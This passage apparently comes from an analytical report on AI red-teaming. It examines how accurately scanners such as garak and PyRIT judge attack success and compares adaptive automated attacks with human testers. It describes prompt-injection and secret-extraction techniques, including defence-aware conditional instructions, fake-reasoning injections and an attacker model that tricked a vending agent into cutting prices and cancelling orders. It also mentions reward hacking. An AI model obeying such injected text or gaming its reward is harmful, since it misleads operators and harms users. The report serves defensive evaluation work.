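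Some of the other margins look too small. The paper gives 0.1% for PyRIT's multi-turn attacks on Command R, but the researchers labelled only 45 such conversations, so a single mistake would be 2.2%. Perhaps a few fractions were printed as percentages, and 0.1% should read 10%. Brokman and colleagues call PyRIT's evaluators the most reliable, and PyRIT does have the lowest simple average of the printed margins, at 8.1 points to Giskard's 8.8. If the tiny values are really fractions, Giskard has the lowest average, at 11.2 points to PyRIT's 12.3. Either way, these two tools, which mostly use language models as evaluators, do better than garak and CyberSecEval, which mostly use rules.

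One of Giskard's rules treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so when a target replied that it was willing to produce unethical content, Giskard wrongly marked the attack as a failure. A garak rule looked for a persona's name followed by a colon, so it missed a successful attack in which the target adopted the persona but left out the colon.

Language models made odder mistakes. In one PyRIT conversation, the target answered a question twice, first with a refusal and then with the advice the attacker wanted. The scorer detected the advice but treated any refusal as a sign that the attack had failed. In a Giskard test, the target refused to help someone hack a school's computers, but Giskard counted this as a successful attack because the refusal didn't include a way for users to report problems. A language model had written that requirement.

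The researchers left out every answer where it was debatable whether the attack had succeeded. This makes their labels more reliable, but real scans produce many such answers, and evaluators presumably judge them less accurately.

### Changing only the evaluator

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, kept the attacks and answers fixed and replaced the evaluator. They ran 25 attack categories from garak 0.13.2 against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts per category. They ran every scan three times at temperature 0, producing about 23,000 prompt-answer pairs. At that temperature, the repeats should be almost identical and add little independent evidence.

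About 82% of garak's built-in evaluators follow rules, such as searching the answer for a string. Erez and colleagues scored each answer with garak's default evaluator, $E_1$, and again with Grok-4.1, a language model that received a general description of what counts as a successful attack, $E_2$. For $N$ answers $y_i$ to prompts $x_i$, the disagreement rate is the share that received different verdicts:

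$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{E_1(x_i, y_i) \neq E_2(x_i, y_i)\}$$

The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of answers in six categories. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% for Continuation to 97% for Misleading, in which the attacker tries to get the target to support a false claim.

Erez and colleagues call the consistency in the six worst categories "near-random", but that doesn't describe the Misleading category, where the two evaluators almost always disagreed. Coin tosses would have agreed about half the time. Either the evaluators used different definitions of success, or at least one gave nearly every answer the same verdict whatever it contained.

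To judge which evaluator was right, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5.2, label the answers in the 22 disputed categories without seeing the evaluators' verdicts. They counted an evaluator as accurate when it agreed with GPT-5.2.

| Attack category | garak's default evaluators | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% |
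| Controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Encoding | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Replay of training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The paper's abstract reports that its method raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. Accuracy here means agreement with GPT-5.2, and Grok-4.1 agreed with it more often than garak's own evaluators did. The averages give every category equal weight, and three categories (Misleading, malware generation and Divergence) account for about 62% of the improvement. Without those three, the averages are about 81% and 88%. The remaining gain is still worthwhile, but a team could get most of the benefit by repairing a few evaluators.

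Replacing the first few of garak's default evaluators raised accuracy to 81.9% for an extra $0.15 per scan, and replacing a further group raised it to 88.6% for $1.66. Replacing all 22 cost $5.25, just over a third of the price of the scan, and was slightly less accurate than replacing 17, because garak's rules did better in four categories. A majority vote of three judges, Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4, reached 88.1%, slightly below Grok-4.1 alone.

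### How far the reported rate can move

The abstract also warns that a reported success rate can vary by up to ±33% depending on the evaluator. This figure is in percentage points and comes from disagreements between two language models, Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2, so it doesn't cover garak's own evaluators.

If the first evaluator alone flags a share $a$ of the answers and the second alone flags a share $b$, they disagree on $a + b$ of the answers, but their success rates differ by only $|a - b|$. For example, if they disagree on 30 answers out of 100, their rates are the same when the disagreements split evenly and differ by 30 points when they all go one way. Erez and colleagues used the full share of disagreements as the margin, so ±33 is a worst case and the actual shift could be much smaller.

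The paper's own data contain a slightly worse case, though. On controversial topics, Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed on 40.5% of the answers, which gives ±40.5 points by the same method. Replacing garak's default evaluator with a language model could change some rates even more. The change could be up to 98 points for Misleading, where the default was wrong on 98% of the answers according to GPT-5.2.

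### Whether the reference labels hold up

All the accuracy figures in the 2026 study depend on GPT-5.2 labelling the answers correctly. To check this, the paper's first author labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.85. This is a good result, but it comes from a single annotator with a stake in the method. Two outside annotators would have shown how often people disagree about the labels.

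The check is strong enough to support the overall comparison. If GPT-5.2 differs from the annotator on 7% of answers, replacing its labels with the annotator's can change any evaluator's accuracy by at most 7 points. In the worst case for the paper's claim, garak's default evaluators would rise from 72.4% to 79.4% and Grok-4.1 would fall from 89.3% to 82.3%, which still leaves Grok-4.1 ahead. With only 200 answers, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 11%. The order could then reverse, but only if nearly every one of GPT-5.2's mistakes counted against garak and in favour of Grok-4.1.

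Some of the mistakes probably follow that pattern. GPT-5.2 labelled 10 of the 14 disputed answers as successful attacks when the annotator did not. Seven of these involved encoded text or terminal control codes, where GPT-5.2 accepted a partial result but the annotator required the whole string. Its instructions were to count any answer that advanced the attacker's goal as a success. In such cases, a rule that looks for the whole string would be right but scored as wrong, while another language model might make the same mistake as GPT-5.2 and be scored as right.

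The figures for single categories have much weaker support. The 200 answers were spread over 25 categories, an average of eight per category, and GPT-5.2 wrongly reported four successes in the encoding category alone. The difference between 71.7% and 73.7% for encoding is therefore not meaningful. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the gaps for Misleading and malware generation, which are very wide.

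Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake an evaluator makes. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics*, a guide for PyRIT users, warns that accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much more common. If 95 of 100 attacks fail, an evaluator that always reports failure is 95% accurate and never finds a successful attack. To correct a reported attack success rate for the evaluator's errors, a team needs the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity, which can't be calculated from accuracy alone.

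### Answers that PyRIT cannot score

An evaluator can also give a wrong result when it has no answer it can read. A provider's content filter may block the answer, the connection may fail, or the target may return a picture to a scorer that accepts only text. According to Microsoft's developer reference *pyrit score*, PyRIT's basic scorers then return 0 or "False" by default, meaning that the attack did not succeed. They do this so that the rest of the program receives a consistent value.

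Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, found this behaviour when they evaluated PyRIT, and argue that it makes a target look safer than it is. Let $u_1$ be the chance that a successful attack produces an answer the scorer can't judge, and $u_0$ the same chance for a failed attack. If the scorer would otherwise catch a share $s$ of the successes, it now catches only $s(1-u_1)$. When $u_1$ is larger than $u_0$, successful attacks are more likely than failed ones to go unjudged. Noumi and colleagues expect $u_1$ to be larger, since a filter is more likely to interrupt an answer that has started to comply. They report no measurements of $u_1$ or $u_0$, so the size of the bias is unknown.

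Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed, and a filter cuts off the answers to eight of these and to four of the failed attacks. A perfect scorer that counts cut-off answers as failures reports a success rate of 12%. One that leaves them out reports 12 of 88, or 13.6%, which is still well below the true 20%. It is most honest to report a range from 12% to 24%, depending on how many of the 12 missing answers were successes.

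Whether a blocked answer should count as a failed attack depends on what the team is testing. If the filter is part of the product and the user never sees the answer, the product has withstood the attack, and PyRIT's default is reasonable. But if the team wants to know what the model would do without the filter, the default hides the cases the team is looking for. A timeout is different because it shows nothing about the model or the filter.

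Noumi and colleagues cite a public issue in PyRIT's code repository that describes the problem, and a code change that partly fixes it. Microsoft's *True/False Scorers* describes the same partial fix. The scorer that detects refusals now reads any remaining text when a filter has blocked only part of an answer, but it still counts a fully blocked answer as a refusal without further checks. The reference page for the basic scorers also still lists the default of 0 or "False", although testers can override it in their own scorers.

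PyRIT can also record an inconclusive attack as something other than a failure. DefectDojo, a program that collects findings from security tools, lists four outcomes in PyRIT's results: success, failure, undetermined and error. It imports undetermined attacks as low-severity findings for a person to read and errors as informational findings, but it doesn't import failures. If a scorer's default "False" leads PyRIT to record a blocked answer as a failure, the security team won't see that answer in DefectDojo.

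The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* for its testing framework, Inspect, distinguishes a scored verdict from a scoring error and from a result for which the scorer reached no verdict. By default, Inspect leaves answers without a verdict out of the rate and counts them separately. As the example showed, this doesn't remove the bias, but it lets readers see how many answers are missing.

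### Responses from toolmakers and other researchers

*Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026), a post on the site of Microsoft's PyRIT project, reports that the team's language-model scorers sometimes flagged off-topic or harmless answers and missed harmful ones that came with disclaimers and polite wording. The team had noticed these errors in its own red-team operations but had not measured them, so it spent months collecting several hundred pairs of prompts and answers, which members of Microsoft's AI red team and outside experts graded by hand.

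PyRIT can now test a scorer against these labels and show its accuracy next to the results of a scan. It stores the measurements under a code computed from the scorer's settings, including the instructions, the scoring rubric, the language model and the temperature. If a team changes any of these settings, PyRIT treats the scorer as a different one and no longer shows the old figures. This is the right approach, since the same instructions can work well with one model and badly with another. But a few hundred examples spread over many kinds of harm provide little evidence of a scorer's accuracy on any one kind, and none come from the user's own application.

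The most telling evidence on garak from its maintainer, NVIDIA, is indirect. NVIDIA's researchers saw reward hacking when they used a garak detector to train their attacker model.

Both scanner experiments come from Fujitsu, and an independent group should repeat them with current versions. Other researchers have raised similar concerns, mostly about research papers rather than scanners. *Position* (2025) lists incompatible judges and a lack of manual checks among the flaws of safety evaluations for language models. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) examines how well calibrated automated judges are and whether an attacker can fool them. The closest thing to confirmation from practice is an anecdote from Noumi and colleagues, whose red-team software reported many successful jailbreaks. When they read the answers, most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

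### Checking the evaluator on your own scan

The published error rates vary too much between attacks and versions for a team to borrow one, so it has to label some of its own answers. Suppose a scan of 2,000 answers flags 200 as successes, a rate of 10%. Two people label 100 of the flagged answers, chosen at random, and agree that 60 are real successes. They also label 200 of the 1,800 unflagged answers and find four that the evaluator missed. The estimated number of real successes is

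$$200 \times \frac{60}{100} + 1{,}800 \times \frac{4}{200} = 120 + 36 = 156$$

or 7.8% of all answers. The second term is the uncertain one. With four misses in 200, the number of missed successes in the whole scan could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to about 90. A team that labelled only the flagged answers would have estimated 6% and never learned that the evaluator misses anything. It should also count the answers on which the two people disagree, because a large number means that the definition of success is unclear, and a better evaluator won't fix that.

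If false alarms are the main problem, a second evaluator can recheck the flagged answers. In an example by Noumi and colleagues, this raises the share of genuine successes among flagged answers from 14% to 57%. The example uses illustrative error rates and assumes that the two evaluators make unrelated mistakes. Asking the same model again with different wording adds little. The second check also discards some genuine successes (15% of those the first evaluator found in this example), so it is more suitable for a team that has too many findings to read than for one that needs to catch every successful attack.

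A success rate should be reported with the evaluator's name and version, the language model and instructions it uses, and the number of answers it couldn't score. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a fall from 20% to 10% came from a safer model or an update to the evaluator. To compare two scans, a team should score both with the same evaluator. PyRIT can apply a new scorer to answers already in its memory, so the team doesn't have to attack the old target again. Before relying on the comparison, the team should label a few answers from each target by hand, because an evaluator that works well on one model's refusals may misclassify another's.

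## Experiments comparing automated attacks with human testers

In April 2025, a study of 1,674 people attacking practice chatbots found that automation beat manual testing. In October, a study of twelve defences found that people succeeded in every scenario, including some where an automated search had failed. The findings sound contradictory because the researchers used "automated" for very different kinds of attack.

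### Scripts and typed prompts on Crucible

Dreadnode runs Crucible, a free site for practising attacks on AI systems. In many of its language-model challenges, the user has to extract a secret string from the model. Users can type into a chat window or send attempts from a script, for which the site supplies sample code. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. They counted successes by user-challenge pair.

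| How the user attacked the challenge | Pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Partly by hand, partly with scripts | 187 | 63.1% |
| With scripts only | 160 | 76.9% |

The paper combines the last two rows and reports that pairs with any automation succeeded 69.5% of the time. Only 1.97% of single attempts worked, but 48.79% of all pairs eventually succeeded because people kept trying.

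The gap remains if the hybrids are counted as manual, with a success rate of 48.1% for manual attempts against 76.9% for scripts alone. The choice of challenges doesn't explain the gap either. Users picked their own methods and might have automated mainly the easy challenges, so I made a rough check using the paper's results for each challenge. Weighting the manual success rates by how often people used automation on each challenge gives an expected rate of about 48%, almost the same as the overall manual rate.

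Differences in persistence are a more serious problem. Someone who writes a script has already decided to spend time on a challenge, while many manual users may have looked briefly and left. If about 60% of the manual failures were people who gave up early, excluding them would close the gap in success rates. The paper has no measure of skill or commitment, so the number who gave up early is unknown.

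The labels add to this problem. Mulla and colleagues first labelled sessions of ten or fewer attempts as manual and sessions of more than 1,000 as automated. For unclear cases, they used two language models, which labelled 580 and 881 sessions as automated and so disagreed on at least 301. They counted a session as automated if either model labelled it that way, and they expect that this rule misclassified some manual sessions. A patient person typing at a steady pace could therefore be labelled automated. More attempts also make a session more likely both to be labelled automated and to end in a solve.

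It is hard to tell how many more attempts the scripts made than the human testers, because the paper's figures conflict. It reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session, but 868 automated sessions averaging 472.5 attempts would total about 410,000, nearly twice the whole dataset. If the manual average is right, the automated average can't be much above 72.

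Two examples from the paper show what each method is good at. In one challenge, a chatbot could read a database but was instructed to keep one table private. An automated session sent 614 variations of a request, and the last one, which misspelled the table's name, retrieved its contents. Few people would have continued through 613 failures. In another challenge, a person needed only 12 attempts to make a model write out its secret as the answer to an imaginary riddle. A script that only varied the wording of a direct request would probably never have tried that approach.

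The speed figures are unusable. Mulla and colleagues report a median solving time of 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes by hand, and call this a factor of 5.2, though it is 7.7. They also give a median of 22 minutes for all solved challenges, which is impossible if the three figures measure the same thing, because the overall median must lie between the medians of the two groups. For the database challenge, they write that automation took 82 minutes and manual work 167, but their results table lists no manual solves. They do warn that the times are biased because nobody writes a script for a challenge that takes two minutes by hand.

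Everyone who wrote the study works for Dreadnode, which sells automated testing. Most of the challenges ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B. In the data, people who used scripts solved more challenges than people who didn't, but it is unknown how much of the difference came from the scripts.

### Twelve defences against search and against people

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the researchers' attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

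All their attacks follow a loop of four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score each by sending it to the target and examining what happens.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the candidates, or the method that produces them, and start again.

Human testers and automated attacks both follow this loop. In the search-based attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro read earlier attempts and their results, then wrote eight new candidates each round. A second model scored each candidate from 1 to 10, which guided the search while every attack was still failing. The program also kept candidates of different lengths and styles so that one early high-scoring candidate didn't displace the rest.

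Nasr and colleagues tested this search on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an assistant reads e-mails, calendars and messages that may contain hidden instructions. They used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and allowed up to 800 calls to the target for each. They compared the search with a static attack, a fixed template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Target model | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median calls to first success |
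|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | MetaSecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Spotlighting uses markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PIGuard is a separate classifier that looks for injections, and MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist them. The medians leave out cases where the search never succeeded.

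The first row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a fixed set of attacks. The static template failed every time against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but the search succeeded in three cases out of four. A single template is a weak baseline, though, and a scanner with hundreds of different prompts would probably have found one that worked. The paper's text slightly overstates the search's success by giving a rate above 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. That is roughly right for three of the four target models, but the rates for GPT-5 Mini were 47% and 69%.

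Information about how a defence works can make an automated attack much more effective. MELON, another of the twelve defences, runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tools' output. If the assistant makes the same tool call again, MELON treats the instruction as coming from that output. The search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without information about the defence. When the researchers told the attacker model how MELON worked, it wrote instructions that applied only when the assistant was not summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

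These automated attacks relied heavily on human expertise. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. For a version that trained the attacker model by reinforcement learning, they designed a scoring function for each defence and gave the model the relevant part of the paper describing that defence. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out reward hacking. A company that only downloads and runs a tool does not get the benefit of this work.

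### How people compared with the search

The same study included a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants typed hidden instructions into a web page and could watch the assistant's reasoning and tool calls. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, the results were:

| Attacker | Share of scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants, counted together | 100% |
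| The best of the three people who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Adaptive search, one run per scenario | 69% |
| The other two people who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The first row compares a crowd with a single run of an automated search, and a crowd has many more chances to succeed at least once. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the search would also have done better with more runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run. The search did better than two of the three individual testers and succeeded in about two fewer scenarios than the best one. This comparison is also rough, because the three testers didn't put equal effort into every scenario.

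Human testers needed fewer calls to the target than the automated search. The best participant used as few as 50, while the search took up to 800 to reach 69%.

In a contest scenario about travel, the success rate against GPT-5 was 0.0% both with and without a defence, which is hard to reconcile with the 100% for people. A few successes may have been lost to rounding, or this scenario may not have been among the 29. The broader finding doesn't depend on this result, since the static attack succeeded in none of the scenarios in the paper's main comparison and people succeeded in all of them.

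### Different things called automation

The two studies mostly agree once the attacks are sorted by what changes between attempts.

| Kind of automation | What changes between attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Nothing, or only the order | The AgentDojo template succeeded 0% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and defence |
| A script that a person adapts | The script's variations, and the person's plan after reading the answers | Crucible users who mixed scripts and manual work solved 63.1% of challenges |
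| Adaptive search | A model rewrites the attack after each round | The search on AgentDojo succeeded 47% to 100% of the time |

Crucible's automated group belongs mainly in the second row. Its members chose a challenge, could read the model's answers and could change their scripts as they went. They were much closer to a penetration tester with a good tool than to an unattended scanner. So the Crucible result doesn't show that a fixed scan beats a person, and the October study gives good reason to think that a fixed scan usually doesn't.

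Neither study tested garak, PyRIT or promptfoo, so the results apply to them only by analogy. Most of garak's probes belong in the first row. PyRIT's multi-turn attacks and Tree of Attacks with Pruning belong in the third. However, a typical run uses fewer than 800 calls per goal and has no information about the target's defences unless the tester supplies it.

Many of the fixed prompts in scanners were first found by hand. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. One participant wrote a template that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A tool could send that handwritten template to thousands of targets.

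In the same study, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that a scanner's developers would do better to store attacks that beat resistant models, even though such attacks are rare.

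Stored attacks also go out of date. When OpenAI replayed a set of successful attacks from this contest against GPT-5.6, none of them worked. An adaptive attacker on the same kind of scenario still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts.

### An attacker that keeps going

A test in April 2026 shows how much the length of an adaptive attack matters. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and tried to extract them. In each round, an attacker model sent ten messages. It then rewrote the five that had come closest to succeeding, looked for patterns in the chatbot's refusals and tried strategies it had neglected. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

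The researchers scored each leak from 0 to 1, with 0.3 points for each secret. The table shows when the score for each defence first reached 0.9, which usually means that all three secrets had leaked.

| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's message | 39 |
| Security rules in the chatbot's instructions | 49 |
| Tags around the user's message | 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 |
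| Security rules at the start and end | 277 |
| All of the above, without an output filter | Not reached in 500 |
| Output filter, alone or with all of the above | Not reached in 500 |

With no defence, the chatbot leaked everything within ten rounds. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, none of the first five defences in the table had reached a score of 0.9, though all had leaked something. The fifth had leaked in only 0.4% of attacks, with a worst score of 0.05, but by round 277 its worst score was 0.95. Deep and colleagues warn against tests shorter than 50 to 100 rounds, but their results suggest that even 100 may be too few, since two defences lasted more than 200. They give only one breaking point per defence, so another run could rank the five differently.

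The output filter is the study's main recommendation, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The filter blocks any answer that contains a piece of the chatbot's instructions word for word. The scorer looks for the same kind of match, so it has almost nothing to find in an answer that gets past the filter. A secret spelled backwards or encoded in base64 would escape both. The researchers say so themselves, but they still describe the filter as the only defence with a perfect record. (They count 15,000 attacks in six runs of 5,000, which would be 30,000. The smaller number seems to be for each of the two configurations with a filter.)

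The combination without an output filter did better than the paper's summary suggests. The attacker got small fragments of the instructions in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the highest score was 0.1, which is too low for the fragments to have included even one secret. This conflicts with the claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke.

Deep and colleagues also compared three chatbots with no added defences. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score. But each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have been a stronger defender, a weaker attacker or both.

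Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company by name. The experiment shows that a short automated test can make a weak defence look strong. It had no human testers, so it doesn't show whether a person would have found the secrets sooner.

### GPT-Red and the 13% figure

In July 2026, OpenAI reported the first experiment in which an automated attacker did far better than people at prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that learned by playing against many defending models at once. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models. The researchers tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios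 and people in 13%.

The 13% is probably the share of human attacks that worked, since the paper uses the term "average ASR" (attack success rate). It can't be the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded. In the original contest, Claude Opus 4.5 was the model that people broke in the fewest scenarios, 13 of 37 (35%), so the share for GPT-5.1 must be higher.

The contest data show how much this choice matters. Participants could try an attack and see the answer before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Across all 13 models, the same 8,648 successes amount to:

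- 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts
- 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions
- at least one success in 35% to 100% of scenarios, depending on the model

GPT-Red could test its ideas on the target before submitting a final attack, and only that attack counted toward its score. A fair comparison would use the success rate of one skilled person who had the same number of trials before submitting one final attack. Wallace and colleagues don't report that rate, or how much time people and the model spent on each scenario.

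Their other comparisons are more informative. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as people when it had to write one attack without seeing the target. It did clearly better once it could query the target and revise, and GPT-Red did better still. So part of the advantage comes from being able to revise, and special training adds more. This fits the October study, in which the adaptive search did far better than the static template.

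It is less clear whether machines also find new kinds of attack. One of GPT-Red's most effective tricks was to plant text that looks like the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's plan as its own. Participants in the 2025 contest had already used this trick in thousands of attempts, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search produced. Wallace and colleagues add that their result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it missed.

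GPT-Red has also worked outside a benchmark. The researchers gave it a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on the simulation, it got the real agent to cut one item's price to $0.50, sell a newly ordered item worth over $100 for the same price and cancel another customer's order. Most security teams couldn't train an attacker on this scale, but they could also practise attacks on a test system first.

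### Time and money

None of these experiments gave people and tools the same hours and budget. The closest match, from ordinary network security, is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), which tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall. It found nine real weaknesses, and 82% of its reports were valid, which implies two false alarms in 11 reports. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional.

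The agents were good at working through long lists of machines and at attacking several at once. They struggled with graphical interfaces and raised more false alarms than the professionals. These findings may partly carry over to AI systems, which also run on servers with ordinary flaws. But the targets were computers on a network, so the study provides little evidence about whether agents or humans are better at talking a chatbot into breaking its rules.

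Makers of tools for attacking AI systems mostly report how fast the tools run. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes an agent that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with 7,727 trials and a success rate of about 85%. A person writing one message a minute would need about 129 hours to run as many trials. According to the paper, such work used to take weeks, but no human team attacked the same model for comparison. The tool also labelled 232 findings as critical. At five minutes each, checking them would take a person about 19 hours, more than six times as long as the attacks took.

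Contests can look cheap by comparison if only the prize money is counted. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe offered $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 per success. That figure leaves out the organisers' work and the unpaid time of everyone who won nothing. The 8,648 attacks also include many near-copies of the same idea.

Researchers are more careful about cost when they compare tools with each other. *AutoPI* (2026) presents an adaptive attacker for prompt injection and tests it against three others at equal cost. Its successful attacks covered 31 of 34 known techniques, while none of the others covered more than 22. Another, specially trained attacker had a higher success rate, but a team looking for a wider range of weaknesses to fix might reasonably prefer AutoPI's. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports a new attacker that succeeded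 in every case on one benchmark against all three target models. This matched the best trained attackers, so the benchmark can't show which of them is better.

A fair comparison between agents and human testers requires equal instructions as well as equal budgets. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that instructions for human testers tend to be long and to draw on their professional knowledge, while instructions for agents more often describe harm in general terms. People also typically attack a chatbot through its normal interface, while agents get programmatic access to a wider range of systems. In a study of hacking contests, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), researchers addressed part of this problem by giving autonomous agents the same description, files and point values for each challenge that human teams received.

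A company can run a small comparison on its own system by giving two testers and one adaptive tool the same test copy of a chatbot, the same goals and one working day each, including time to set up the tool and check its findings. Suppose the testers find six real weaknesses and the tool finds nine, with three in both lists. The company would have missed three of the 12 weaknesses by using only the tool, and six by using only the testers.

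The overlap also gives a rough idea of what neither found. If the two searches were independent, the testers' success rate on the tool's findings (three out of nine) would be the same as their rate on all weaknesses, so the estimated total would be

$$\frac{6 \times 9}{3} = 18$$

Six weaknesses would then remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both sides tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

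## Tests of systems in the cloud and on an organisation's own servers

In most of the experiments so far, attackers queried a model with little else around it. A system in use also has filters, usage limits and serving software, and a team's access to these depends on who runs them. In a cloud service, the provider runs them, and the team sees little more than a web address. On its own servers, a team can test every part but is also responsible for patching them all.

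### What a tester reaches at a cloud address

A scanner sends text to the cloud model's address and gets text back. The provider keeps the weights, so the tester cannot run gradient attacks on the model. The provider may also filter prompts before they reach the model. If the filter blocks a prompt, the tester receives a stock message instead of a reply from the model.

In *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, Fox (2025) tested a shopping assistant for a fictional outdoor store. The assistant looks up products in a database and passes them to a language model along with the customer's question. Fox attacked it with Microsoft's automated red-teaming agent, changing the language model between scans. Two of the models ran in Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own machine.

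| Model | Where it ran | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Azure, behind Microsoft's content filter | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ollama | 2% |
| Hermes 3 3B | Ollama | 12.5% |

The table doesn't establish that the cloud is safer, because the model and the filter both changed between the tests. The filter caught many of the attacks on GPT-4o mini. Fox expects the rate would be 0% without the filter too, because OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests, but Fox didn't test this. To measure the model's own rate, a team can count the filter's stock messages separately from the model's refusals and include only the prompts that reached the model.

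The numbers are also small. Hermes failed on 7 of 56 attacks. If the other scans were the same size, Llama's 2% was a single attack, and GPT-4o mini's score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. One of the successful attacks is doubtful. Asked about making a gun, the assistant recommended a satellite navigator and added that it was unsuitable for the purpose. The evaluator counted this as a success because the assistant had tried to answer. The reply gave no information about guns, but a shop might well agree with the evaluator, since it wouldn't want its products mentioned in that conversation at all.

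### Limits, updates and permission

Rate limits lengthen a scan. At 60 calls a minute, 20,000 calls take five and a half hours. If the tool counts calls the provider rejects as failed attacks, sending calls faster makes the target look safer. The limit is also a weak defence if it applies per account, because an attacker can open several accounts.

A provider can replace the model or retune the filter without changing the address. Suppose a team measures an attack success rate of 12% on Monday, adds a security rule to the chatbot's instructions, and measures 6% on Friday. The rule may have halved the rate, or the provider may have made an update on Wednesday. The team can separate the two effects by alternating between the old and new instructions on the same day, since an update would then affect both. Requesting a dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, also helps, as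 does repeating a small fixed set of prompts every week. If the results for those prompts shift while the team's settings stay the same, the older scan results no longer apply to the system.

Testers also need permission. Microsoft has not required advance approval for penetration tests on Azure since 15 June 2017, but customers may test only resources they own and must follow its rules of engagement. The waiver doesn't cover Microsoft's other cloud services. An April 2025 copy of the rules prohibits scanning or testing anything that belongs to Microsoft or another customer, and gaining access to anyone else's data. On a plain reading, a bank may attack the chatbot it built on Azure but not the servers on which Microsoft runs the model. The current version puts all forms of security testing under one set of rules.

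Rules differ even within one brand. According to the documentation for Azure in China, customers must get approval before testing and apply at least seven days ahead, because a test can look exactly like a real attack. The same page also contains a statement that no approval is needed, which seems to be left over from the international version. Testers should follow the stricter rule. An older edition of Microsoft's rules, reproduced in Netrun Security's *Azure Pentesting Notes*, banned high-traffic automated tests. Anyone planning a scan of 20,000 calls should check whether their provider currently has such a ban.

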